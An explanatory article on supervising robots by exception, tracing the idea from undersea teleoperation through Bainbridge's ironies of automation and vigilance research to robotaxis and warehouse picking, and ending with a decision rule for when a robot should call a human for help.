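# Supervising robots by exception: the human who steps in only when something fails

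## What does it mean to supervise a robot only when it fails?

In supervision by exception, a robot works without waiting for approval, and a human supervisor stands by to step in when the robot cannot handle something. Warehouses, driverless-taxi fleets, factories and search-and-rescue teams use some form of it. The supervisor may be a metre from the robot or in another city, and may look after one robot or many.

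Depalletising, the job of unloading boxes from a pallet onto a conveyor, provides an ordinary example. Suppose a pallet arrives in a glossy film that is new to the robot's vision software. The film reflects the ceiling lights, so the software misjudges where one box ends and the next begins, and the suction gripper closes on a loose fold and loses its hold. The robot tries a second spot, loses the box again, then stops its arm and sends an alert. Without walking over to the robot, a supervisor who has been attending to another one opens the camera image and clicks on a box and on a flat patch where the gripper can get a seal. The robot then resumes unloading without anyone steering it.

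The example is invented, but it resembles real cases. RoboticsTomorrow (2023), describing software from the American firm Plus One Robotics, lists new packaging, highly reflective wrap and broken packages as things that typically confuse a picking robot. The firm's system can also request help before it drops anything. Packaging World's *Pearson Packaging Systems robotic depalletizer* explains that the software scans the layers of the pallet for the best place to grip and turns to a growing library of stored data when the image is inconclusive. If its confidence in the pick is still too low, it sends a request to a remote person, who manually selects the item and the pick point. The notice gives a response time of under six seconds, but this figure comes from a product announcement, not an independent trial.

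A robot fails when it attempts something the task requires and does not achieve it, as when it drops a box. An exception is any situation the robot cannot or should not resolve alone, whether or not anything has gone wrong yet, such as low confidence before a pick. Supervisors handle many exceptions in which nothing has failed. In Plus One Robotics' *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, one of the firm's remote supervisors describes a request that shows an empty blue tote. The crew chief clicks "Empty" and the robot moves on to the next one. "Only when it fails" is a loose description because much of the work is making small judgements that prevent failures.

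### From undersea arms to management by exception

The idea predates warehouse robots. In the 1970s Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, and his colleagues worked on machines for the deep sea, where commercial divers were dying at an alarming rate. Remote-controlled arms were clumsy, and no computer of the time could manage the one-off jobs that came up on the seabed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how an operator's work might change with the degree of automation. Sheridan used the term "supervisory control" for the middle course between manual control and full automation. A person sets goals and gives occasional instructions, while a computer senses the result of each movement and corrects the next one by itself.

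SUPERMAN, an experimental MIT system, worked this way. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator first guided the arm to the nut and pressed a button to record the position. The computer then gripped the nut, turned it half a revolution and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set force, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm went back and turned it again. If the force stayed low, the nut had come free and the routine ended. At any moment the operator could press a stop button or take over by pulling on the control stick. In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan describe the underlying principle that the operator handles the unpredictable parts of a task and leaves the well-defined parts to the machine.

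Sheridan distinguished five things that a supervisor does: planning, teaching (instructing the machine), monitoring, intervening, and learning from the outcome. Olson and Wuennenberg apply these to uncrewed aircraft in *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft*. The SUPERMAN operator planned and taught a good deal. In supervision by exception, engineers do most of that work before the shift begins, and the supervisor mainly monitors and intervenes. This is an odd kind of automation, because the human has to take back the machine's work at short notice, often in the cases that the designers understood least. The National Academies define automation as a device or system that performs all or part of a function that a human operator used to perform, and treat the transfer as permanent.

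How much authority the machine has while it works is a further matter. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-step scale that runs from full human control to full computer control, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated it. Three of the steps are enough for present purposes:

- At level 5 the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the human approves.
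- At level 6 the computer gives the human a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
- At level 7 the computer acts and informs the human afterwards, so any intervention comes once the action, and perhaps the trouble, has begun.

A supervisor who had to approve every pick the depalletising robot made would do little else all day, and the employer would save hardly any labour. Giving the supervisor a few seconds to veto each pick would slow the robot and still demand constant attention. Picking robots therefore make the great majority of picks without waiting for the supervisor.

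Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, described the same choice for pilots. Under management by consent, the automation waits for the pilot's consent before starting a new phase of flight or a critical procedure. The Airbus A320 would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. Under management by exception, the machine acts without approval and the human intervenes only in unusual cases. Olson and Wuennenberg illustrate the difference with collision avoidance. An uncrewed aircraft under management by consent requests permission before it turns away from another aircraft, whereas under management by exception it turns at once and the operator can override the manoeuvre afterwards.

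The operator then has one fewer decision to make, but the job may become harder because the operator has to recognise what the aircraft is doing and why, and needs a way to change it. Requiring consent does not fully solve the problem, because people struggle to give properly informed approval when time is short.

### Who notices the trouble

The ten-step scale ranks authority over decisions but does not specify who should notice when a decision turns out badly. Parasuraman and colleagues partly fill this gap by applying the levels separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A robot can be highly automated in carrying out its actions but poor at analysing whether they worked. A person then has to notice the failures, sometimes without anyone having planned it that way.

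The most important division in supervision by exception is between watching and being on call. A watching supervisor must notice the failure unaided and act. An on-call supervisor may be doing other work until the robot or a monitoring system detects the trouble and calls them.

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people each supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnel systems. Participants could help once per run by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to head towards. In three of the runs the robot eventually got stuck. In the other it kept moving but chose a bad route late in the mission, going down a long tunnel it had already covered instead of a short one it had not. Only a few participants recognised and corrected this, and in that run the robot covered more ground alone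 than it did with human help. A robot moving steadily in the wrong direction is harder to spot than one that has stopped, because it looks much like one that is working.

These participants started the task fresh and ready to intervene, but a supervisor's attention declines over a long shift. Most participants said they preferred help to begin with an explicit request from the robot. This preference looked stronger among novices, but expertise had no statistically significant effect on the answers.

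A supervisor doesn't have to watch a robot that calls for help, as long as the robot detects its failures reliably. The picking robot in Robotics 24/7's *How supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving* calls when its confidence falls below a threshold, so it sends no call when it is confident but wrong. A separate monitoring system can catch some of those cases. In *Body and Soul* (2026), the monitor is an AI model that oversees the software moving the robot. It can step in when an automatic alert reports that the robot has stalled, or without an alert, for example after a dropped object or an unsafe motion. In 48 test scenes, the robot failed both with and without the monitor. The monitor intervened in 46 of these scenes, but only 35 had triggered a stall alert, so in at least 11 it acted on some other sign.

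Those interventions did not save the task. *Body and Soul* traces the breakdown to what followed them, whether the corrective grasp, the retry or the handover back to the robot. Good detection is necessary for rescue but far from sufficient. The monitor also made mistakes. After what may have been a false alert, it told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn.

A related difficulty for human supervisors is situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For the pallet in glossy film, the supervisor has to see that the gripper has lost the box twice, understand that the film caused this, rather than a weak vacuum pump, and expect the same trouble on the next layer. A supervisor in the watching role can build up this knowledge and still lose it, while one in the on-call role starts without it and has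 to assemble it from a camera image and a short message. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell estimated that delays from lost situation awareness cut the capacity of a person supervising several drones by 36%, even in a highly automated system under management by exception. The comparison was with a model that left out waiting times altogether.

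### Ways of stepping in

An intervention is any act by which the supervisor changes what the robot does. The simplest is stopping the robot, which requires only judging that it should stop moving. The supervisor can also advise the robot, leaving it in control but giving it a missing piece of information, such as a pick point or a waypoint. Advising from a distance is usually called remote assistance. In a takeover, the human controls the robot directly, either by grasping a steering wheel or by controlling the vehicle from a distance, which is called remote driving. Someone may also have to clear a fault physically by cutting away the film, pulling out a crushed box, or setting a fallen robot upright.

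Few supervisors can do all of these. The remote supervisor in the depalletising example cannot cut the film. Olson and Wuennenberg observe that the Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, offered only limited manual control, so an operator who disliked what it was doing mostly had to give it new instructions. The usefulness of advice also depends on the adviser. In the tunnel study, Jiang and colleagues found that a novice's waypoint made no significant difference to the area the robot covered, while participants with moderate or substantial experience improved on the robot's own performance. The most experienced group had only five members, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

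Designers must also decide who may switch control between the machine and the human. Jiang and Odom (2018), in *Toward Initiative Decision-Making for Distributed Human-Robot Teams*, report a long-standing disagreement about this. Some argue that the human should have the final say over when and how automation changes. Others argue that the machine must have final authority in time-critical situations, because a person cannot respond fast enough.

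How much time the supervisor has depends largely on what the robot can do by itself when it fails. A minimal risk condition is a stable state, such as a safe stop, that a machine can reach when it cannot continue. The depalletising arm reaches one by holding still, and the warehouse loses some output if the supervisor is slow to respond. A driverless car that stops in a live traffic lane may endanger other people, and a fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air at all. An employer can put the supervisor on call if the machine can reliably reach a safe state unaided. Otherwise, somebody has to be able to act within seconds, and in practice that usually means watching.

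Five common jobs differ along both lines, who notices the trouble and what the supervisor then does about it:

| Job | Who must notice the trouble | Usual interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver in a test vehicle | The driver (watching role) | Takeover, stopping |
| Robotaxi remote assistant | The vehicle (on-call role) | Advising |
| Warehouse exception handler | The robot (on-call role) | Advising; staff on site clear faults |
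| Co-worker beside a robot arm | Mostly the co-worker (watching role) | Stopping, physically clearing a fault |
| Search-and-rescue operator | Mostly the operator (watching role) | Advising, takeover |

The robotaxi assistant is the clearest on-call case. At Waymo, the car keeps control while a remote person responds to its request for help. The co-worker fits the scheme least well. Like an on-call supervisor, he or she has other work to do, but often has to notice a jam or a misplaced part without an alert. Search-and-rescue operators may move between the two roles within one mission, depending on how much their robot can report about its difficulties.

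### Why employers keep the role

The reason engineers give most readily for keeping a human available is rare cases. The undersea researchers of the 1970s held that fixed automation could not perform jobs that differ each time, and warehouse firms now say something similar about AI. After Plus One Robotics' vision systems had passed one billion picks, co-founder Erik Nieves told Robotics 24/7 that he and his colleagues built the company on the premise that AI would never be quite good enough alone. He also sells the human help, which is a reason to treat his "never" with some caution as the software improves.

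An engineer can try to remove every rare case in advance, with each one costing more than the last, or can accept an imperfect robot and pay a person to help it occasionally. Plus One Robotics' *Robots work people rule* argues for paying the person, because the robot can then start work now. According to Packaging World, the depalletising system stores each human answer for later machine learning. If that works as intended, familiar exceptions should become less frequent, and those that still reach the supervisor should be more unusual on average.

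Employers also keep a supervisor to reassure the public and to satisfy the law. A robotaxi company can tell a nervous passenger that a person is available, and some laws, including Germany's on driverless vehicles, require human technical supervision. These motives put less pressure on an employer to make sure the supervisor is effective. A warehouse that relies on supervisors to resolve rare cases will soon notice if they do it badly, because its robots will stand idle. A company that employs them chiefly for reassurance or compliance may get what it wants from their presence, even if they have little chance of noticing or correcting a failure.

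## Why is it hard to watch a robot that rarely fails?

As a robot improves, the person watching it has less to notice, so even an employer who wants an effective supervisor may not get one. The safety driver in the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, had this kind of job. Psychologists have studied such work since the Second World War, but mostly with radar screens, cockpits and industrial control rooms, so applying their findings to robots takes some care.

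### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Lisanne Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the problem. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about the operators of automated industrial plants. She used "irony" to mean an arrangement that produces the opposite of its intended result.

Her argument starts with the designer. A designer who regards people as unreliable will automate as much as possible, leaving the operator with the tasks that are hard to automate. Nobody chose these tasks because people do them well, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting the operator in them. In the warehouse, the robot unloads the plain cardboard boxes, and the supervisor is left with items with glossy film or crushed corners. The operator also has to deal with problems caused by the designer's own mistakes.

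The operator has to monitor the automation and take over when it goes wrong, which requires manual skill. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent months watching the automation may perform like a novice. A clumsy correction also makes it hard to tell whether the readings reflect a fault in the plant or the correction itself. Taking over demands more skill than ordinary operation because something has usually already gone wrong.

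Knowledge also fades, because people remember best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching cannot replace that experience. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Someone hired this year to supervise warehouse robots may never have manually controlled a robot arm.

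Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who has to take over in an emergency gets no such preparation.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was close to impossible, even though it looks easier than taking over. She held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that hardly changes. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not ensure attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, the employer installed the computer because it makes certain decisions faster and with more information than a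 person could, so the operator cannot check each decision as the computer makes it and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a 1987 accident in which the crew of a Northwest Airlines jet tried to take off from Detroit without setting the flaps and slats correctly. The crew relied on an automatic system to warn them of such a mistake, but it failed to, and all but one of the people on board died.

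Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. A robot that fails only twice a year gives its supervisor almost no practice, so the employer has to provide it some other way.

Kaber and Endsley separate several weaknesses that this account combines. Suppose a box is slipping from the depalletising robot's gripper. A supervisor with a vigilance decrement has been watching for too long and does not notice the slip. A complacent supervisor has stopped checking this robot because it usually works. A supervisor who has lost situation awareness sees the box slip but does not understand why, or what the robot will do next. Kaber and Endsley also include the decay of manual skill, which hampers the supervisor's response after noticing the problem.

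### What happens over a long watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more of the blips on their screens as their watch went on, even though they were well trained and had every reason to try hard. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory at the request of the Royal Air Force. In his two-hour clock test, published in 1948, participants watched a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and had to report an occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more gradually after that, according to the book chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*.

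Many later experiments found the same decline. It was typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, reproduce results from three laboratories. The detection rate fell from about 85% to about 75% in one and from around 70% to a little over 50% in the other two.

All three laboratories presented about 30 signals an hour, far more than a good robot would produce. A robot that makes 1,000 picks an hour and fails on one in 10,000 fails only once every ten hours. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect signals more slowly and less accurately when the uneventful events between them come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. Speeding up a robot may therefore make it harder to watch, even if it is just as reliable.

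Researchers still dispute why watchers report fewer signals as time passes. A watcher may have become worse at telling signals from non-signals, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity. Or the watcher may see as well as before but want stronger evidence before reporting anything, which psychologists call a stricter criterion. The watcher may also have looked away or daydreamed for a while. A stricter criterion reduces false alarms along with correct detections, so researchers try to separate the explanations by counting both.

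Researchers have not settled from the counts whether watchers lose sensitivity or adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. According to Klein and Feltmate, in 1963 Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. In 1979 Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the watcher has to compare each one with a remembered standard. In 1995 See and colleagues reviewed 138 experimental conditions and found losses of sensitivity in a much wider range of tasks.

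Thomson and colleagues challenged that finding in 2016. They argued that participants in modern experiments raise so few false alarms that the number can hardly fall, which makes a stricter criterion look like lost sensitivity. They asked people to watch for words naming four-legged creatures, and mixed in the names of other creatures to attract more false alarms. When they compared only the responses to these two kinds of word, the loss of sensitivity disappeared but the stricter criterion remained. Other researchers criticised both the reasoning and the method. Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses are artefacts, but they consider it unwarranted to conclude that no vigilance task reduces sensitivity.

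Knowing why a supervisor finds it hard to watch the robot would help an employer choose a remedy. A clearer camera image may help a supervisor who can no longer tell a good grip from a bad one, but it will do little for someone whose mind has wandered. A supervisor who has become reluctant to press the stop button may need reassurance that a false alarm will not count against them.

Psychologists also disagree about the reason for the decline. Some think that sustained watching exhausts a limited mental resource, and others that the monotony lets the mind wander. Craig suggested in 1978 that people begin by expecting too many signals and then reduce their reports to match the true rate, and his analysis of 30 published studies supported the idea. If he was right, part of the decline is sensible learning. A supervisor who has correctly learned that the robot seldom fails will need stronger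 evidence to conclude that it has failed.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to real work. The laboratory tasks are mostly simple, and more complex ones have produced contradictory results. When Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and his associates used displays with 6 to 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although participants missed a fair number of signals throughout. Klein and Feltmate point out that researchers need plenty of false alarms to measure sensitivity properly, so they alter the task to produce them, which makes it less like the jobs that prompted the research.

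Experiments with simulated cars come closer to robot supervision. In one, participants spent a 40-minute drive watching for hazards that a partly automated car might fail to handle. They detected fewer hazards as the drive went on, and fewer when the monitoring was more demanding. They also reported high workload and stress, even though the car was doing most of the driving. People who watch robots will probably show some decline too. Its size will depend on the display, the pace of the work and the supervisor's other tasks, so we can't estimate it from the results of Mackworth's clock test.

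### Relying on the machine and losing the thread

A supervisor who has just started a shift may also miss a failure, because of automation complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this with 40 people in a simple flight simulation. Participants steered by hand and managed fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants had to catch themselves. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

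After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures. This group included people whose routine was consistently unreliable, which suggests that they relaxed because the automation was predictable. When monitoring was the only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability.

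That last result separates complacency from the vigilance decrement, which appears in people who have nothing to do but watch. Complacency seems to depend on having other work that competes for attention. Extra duties may therefore keep a supervisor alert but also give them a reason to stop checking the robot. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. A busy person can be right to check a reliable machine less often, and doing so is complacency only when they check less often than the machine's reliability justifies.

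A supervisor who is looking straight at the robot can still fail if they have lost situation awareness. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a decision. When they made the system fail, participants took longer to make decisions, and this delay was associated with low situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working out what to do to passively receiving the answer. The amount of awareness participants lost depended considerably on how much control they kept.

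A person whom automation has removed from direct control is badly placed to resume it, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Automation can make this worse by hiding a fault. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine so well that the pilot did not notice. When the autopilot stopped compensating, the jet fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. A picking robot that runs its vacuum pump harder to make up for a leaking seal would hide the leak in much the same way. Bainbridge had already warned of this problem and argued that automatic systems should fail obviously.

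Giving a machine more of the work does not necessarily reduce a person's awareness, and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* notes that early experiments disagreed about this. Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments in 2014. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people had lower situation awareness and performed worse when the automation failed. These problems were most likely to appear once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. Robots supervised by exception go further, because they also carry out the actions they select.

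### Rare things are easier to miss

People miss targets more often when they are rare, even in short tasks where they are actively searching. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects, a task similar to baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, they also decided much more quickly that an image had none. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) summarises the usual explanation, which is that people who rarely find a target demand more evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner.

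Some of these misses may come from pressing the wrong button. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, ran a similar search with 20 participants and let half of them reverse their previous answer by pressing a key. When 2% of the images contained a tool, participants without the key missed 31% of the tools, while those with it missed 10%. Many had evidently recognised the tool just after pressing the button for "absent". The effect of rarity was not statistically significant in the group that could correct its answers.

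This is encouraging for jobs in which a mistake can still be corrected. A warehouse supervisor who realises a moment too late that the robot has picked the wrong box can still retrieve it, whereas a safety driver who reacts too late usually can't undo the error. But a supervisor who watches continuously doesn't press a key after each uneventful pick, so hurried key presses may explain fewer of the misses. Fleck and Mitroff also warn against treating all rare-target jobs alike. Radiologists take 30 to 90 seconds over an X-ray, and a large study of them found that rarity had no significant effect on accuracy.

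Supervisors may be most likely to miss the rarest kinds of failure. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs examined millions of searches for prohibited items by players of a baggage-screening game. Of the 78 kinds of item, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A supervisor who reliably spots dropped boxes may therefore still miss a kind of failure that the robot has produced only once.

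### Can a better robot leave more failures uncaught?

If people catch a smaller share of failures as failures become rarer, improving the robot could in principle make the whole arrangement worse. Whether it does depends on the numbers, and those below are assumptions chosen to show how it could happen.

| Robot and supervisor | Failures per 1,000 runs | Share caught | Uncaught failures per 1,000 runs |
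|---|---|---|---|
| Old robot, very attentive supervisor | 1 | 95% | 0.05 |
| Old robot, less attentive supervisor | 1 | 80% | 0.20 |
| Improved robot, either supervisor | 0.1 | 30% | 0.07 |

Suppose a robot fails once in 1,000 runs, and its very attentive supervisor misses one failure in 20. Engineers then make the robot ten times more reliable. With so little to find, the supervisor now catches only 30% of failures, and uncaught failures rise by 40%, from 0.05 to 0.07 per 1,000 runs.

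If the supervisor initially caught only 80% of failures, the same improvement cuts uncaught failures from 0.20 to 0.07, or by almost two-thirds. The robot and the final catch rate are the same in both cases, and only the initial catch rate differs.

The rate of uncaught failures is the robot's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures the supervisor misses. Making the robot more reliable reduces uncaught failures as long as the failure rate falls by a larger factor than the missed share grows. In this example, the failure rate falls by a factor of ten. The very attentive supervisor goes from missing 5% of failures to missing 70%, a 14-fold increase, so more failures go uncaught than before. Uncaught failures decrease with the less attentive supervisor, whose missed share grows only 3.5-fold, from 20% to 70%.

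A tenfold improvement therefore cannot increase the number of missed failures if the supervisor was already missing more than 10% of them, because even missing every remaining failure would leave fewer missed than before. The laboratory watchers described earlier were missing 15% or more at the start of the session, so a tenfold improvement would always help people like them. A supervisor with an easy view of large, obvious failures could well miss less than 10%, and in that case the improvement could lead to more missed failures.

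Wolfe and colleagues' results point the same way. Their participants would have missed 35 tools per 1,000 images when half the images contained a tool, but only three when 1% did, because the share missed rose about fourfold while tools became 50 times rarer. The result from the baggage game is less clear. The share missed was about nine times higher for ultra-rare items than for common ones, while the frequencies at the edges of the two bands, 0.15% and 1%, differ by a factor of less than seven. Those frequencies are limits, not averages, so they do not establish that the total number of misses rose.

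The example counts every failure as equally serious. If the improved robot has stopped dropping boxes but still occasionally swings its arm at a passer-by, its uncaught failures could do more harm even though there are fewer of them. The example also shows how little the supervisor of a very reliable robot achieves. The attentive supervisor originally caught 0.95 failures per 1,000 runs and now catches 0.03, about a thirtieth as many, while the employer pays for the same hours of watching.

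### What helps a supervisor to notice

Remedies for inattention deserve some suspicion. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's idea to human factors, her own field, and argue that its standard solutions, including training, procedures and more automation, can worsen the problems they are meant to reduce. Mackworth found that simply urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

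Breaks have much better support. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour rest or even a telephone call mid-session could reduce or remove the decline in performance. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Much of the loss comes in the first 15 minutes, so a two-hour watch with a break only at the end is probably too long.

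Changing supervisors every 20 minutes to keep them alert conflicts with the need for situation awareness. On such short shifts, the operators who arrived up to half an hour early to get a feel for the plant would have spent more time preparing than watching. Giving the same supervisor short breaks avoids this problem, but somebody or something must cover each break unless the robot can safely stand still for 30 seconds.

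Having operators periodically take manual control helps their skill more directly than their attention. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that is impractical. At one plant she knew of, operators switched to manual control at night when no manager was present, so the idea appeals to at least some operators. On a picking robot, ten minutes of manual control would slightly reduce output. In a driverless car on a public road, it could add risks, and a simulator would be safer.

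A more ambitious version keeps the person involved all the time. Kaber and Endsley had 30 students clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the centre, dividing the work between student and computer in ten different ways. The students cleared considerably more boxes when they did the planning and the computer helped carry it out than when they did everything by hand. Results were worse when the computer shared the planning than when the student planned alone. The automation "failed" by handing control back to the student for a minute at a time, so the experiment tested how well students recovered, not whether they could detect a hidden fault. An employer who adopted this arrangement would also give up supervision by exception and much of the labour it saves.

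Another proposal is to add artificial failures so that the supervisor sees failures more often. Airport security software similarly inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans. The evidence for this approach is mostly indirect. People detect a larger share of signals when signals are frequent, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that those who train with frequent signals continue to do better after the signals become rare. Artificial failures also let the employer tell supervisors at once whether they were right, whereas supervisors may never learn about real failures they missed. Such immediate feedback could reduce or eliminate the decrement in Mackworth's experiments.

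In the earlier example, suppose the employer adds nine simulated failures for every real one in 10,000 runs. The supervisor would then encounter one failure in every 1,000 runs, as with the old robot. If the catch rate returned to 95%, uncaught real failures would drop from 0.07 to 0.005 per 1,000 runs. This is the best case, and it depends on simulated failures that look like real ones. Judging by the ultra-rare items, a supervisor who practises on dropped boxes may get no better at spotting a kind of failure that nobody thought to simulate.

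Bainbridge argued against seeding failures by deliberately making the computer fail more often, because the operator would stop trusting it. She cited an experiment in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer as well. Her objection has less force against a simulated failure on the supervisor's screen that disappears as soon as the supervisor responds. However, a supervisor who has learned to expect tests may respond more casually to a real failure.

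Attention monitoring usually uses a camera to track the supervisor's eyes and sounds a warning when they close or turn away. It can detect some lapses, but a daydreaming supervisor may keep looking at the robot, and an eye camera cannot detect that a supervisor has adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a failure. Response times may be more informative. Jenkins's participants had to press a button whenever a light flashed, and they detected the main signals best when they were also responding quickly to the light. A robot's routine questions could serve the same purpose as the light, but answering them would be another task that competes with watching the robot.

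A second observer is the most expensive remedy, and two observers could still miss about half of all failures. If each independently caught 30%, together they would catch 51%. The improved robot would then have 0.049 uncaught failures per 1,000 runs, almost the same as the old robot with one very attentive supervisor. Real observers are unlikely to be independent, because they watch the same reliable robot and each may assume that the other is checking. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated aid even when it is wrong, affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Their finding concerns decision aids, not pairs of people watching a robot, but it gives little reason to expect two observers to do twice as well as one.

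Changing the signal may improve detection more than changing the supervisor. People detect signals better when the signals are stronger or last longer, up to about four seconds, and better still when a sound and an image carry the same information. Bainbridge recommended an alarm for any unlikely event that somebody must notice quickly and, if necessary, a second alarm to check the first. An employer who follows this advice far enough changes the supervisor's job from watching the robot to being on call.

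## When should a robot call for help?

A supervisor can safely be on call only if the robot can detect when it is in trouble. Researchers who train robots with human help call this arrangement "robot-gated" intervention. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes two rules the robot needs, one for when to switch to the human and one for when to stop requesting help. The robot must apply the first rule without knowing what the human would do in its place, and the rule has to balance two kinds of error.

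### Unnecessary calls and missing calls

A robot typically computes a score for how likely it is to fail and calls for help when the score passes a threshold. The score is sometimes too high for attempts that would succeed and too low for attempts that will fail. A lower threshold therefore catches more failures that would otherwise go unnoticed, but it also interrupts the supervisor more often when the robot would have managed alone.

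The figures below are invented to show the effect. They assume 10,000 picks, of which 100 would fail without help.

| Threshold for calling | Failures caught | Missing calls | Unnecessary calls | Share of calls that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 2 | 1,485 | 6% |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| High | 60 | 40 | 99 | 38% |

At the medium threshold, the robot calls for help on only 5% of the picks that would have succeeded. More than four in five calls are still unnecessary, because successful picks far outnumber failures. Moving to the high threshold spares the supervisor almost 400 interruptions but lets 30 more failures through. Engineers can reduce both errors at once only by improving the score itself, for example with a better camera or more training examples of failures.

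Designers of safety alarms usually set a low threshold to miss as few critical events as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and notes that most of the resulting alarms are false. People who have heard many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or not at all, which is one form of alert fatigue.

Robots are especially likely to overload their operators with alarms. *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (2018) points out that a robot can behave unusually many times a day without ever failing, so a detector that reacts to unusual behaviour will raise many needless alarms. The usual remedy at the time was to adjust the threshold at which an alarm stayed on the operator's panel, which risked hiding a genuine alarm that occurred only once. The paper also describes an alternative in which the operator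 receives every alert at first, and a simple model learns from the ones the operator dismisses. A tired operator who dismissed genuine alerts would presumably teach the model to hide those too.

The evidence on alert fatigue is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied less with collision warnings that were often false, and others in which the false alarm rate hardly affected compliance. In one study, false alarms had a benefit, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system suffered less when it missed a real hazard.

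*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines "reliance" as a person's tendency to accept the absence of an alarm as a true sign that nothing is wrong. An on-call supervisor has to rely on the robot in this sense to do any other work, so if the robot needs help but doesn't call, the supervisor probably won't notice until the consequences appear.

Several studies have found that false alarms damage human performance and trust more than misses do. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) gives a reason not to generalise from them: a driverless train loses some time if it brakes for an object it has mistaken for a person, but it may kill someone if it fails to detect them. The better threshold therefore depends on how much harm each type of error does.

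### A decision rule

Suppose a robot has a chance *p* of failing if it carries on alone, and a chance *q* of failing after human help. A failure causes a loss *L*, and interrupting the supervisor costs *c*. Carrying on has an expected cost of *pL*, and calling has an expected cost of *qL* + *c*. The robot should call when the first is greater than the second, that is, when

(*p* − *q*)*L* > *c*.

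The left side is the expected loss that help would prevent. Dividing by *L* gives the threshold *q* + *c*/*L*, and the robot should call when *p* is above it.

If a failure wastes 100 minutes of work, an interruption takes two minutes, and the robot still fails 5% of the time after help, the robot should call when its chance of failing alone is above 7% (0.05 + 2/100). Calling loses seven minutes on average. Carrying on alone loses an average of six minutes when the chance of failure is 6%, and ten minutes when it is 10%.

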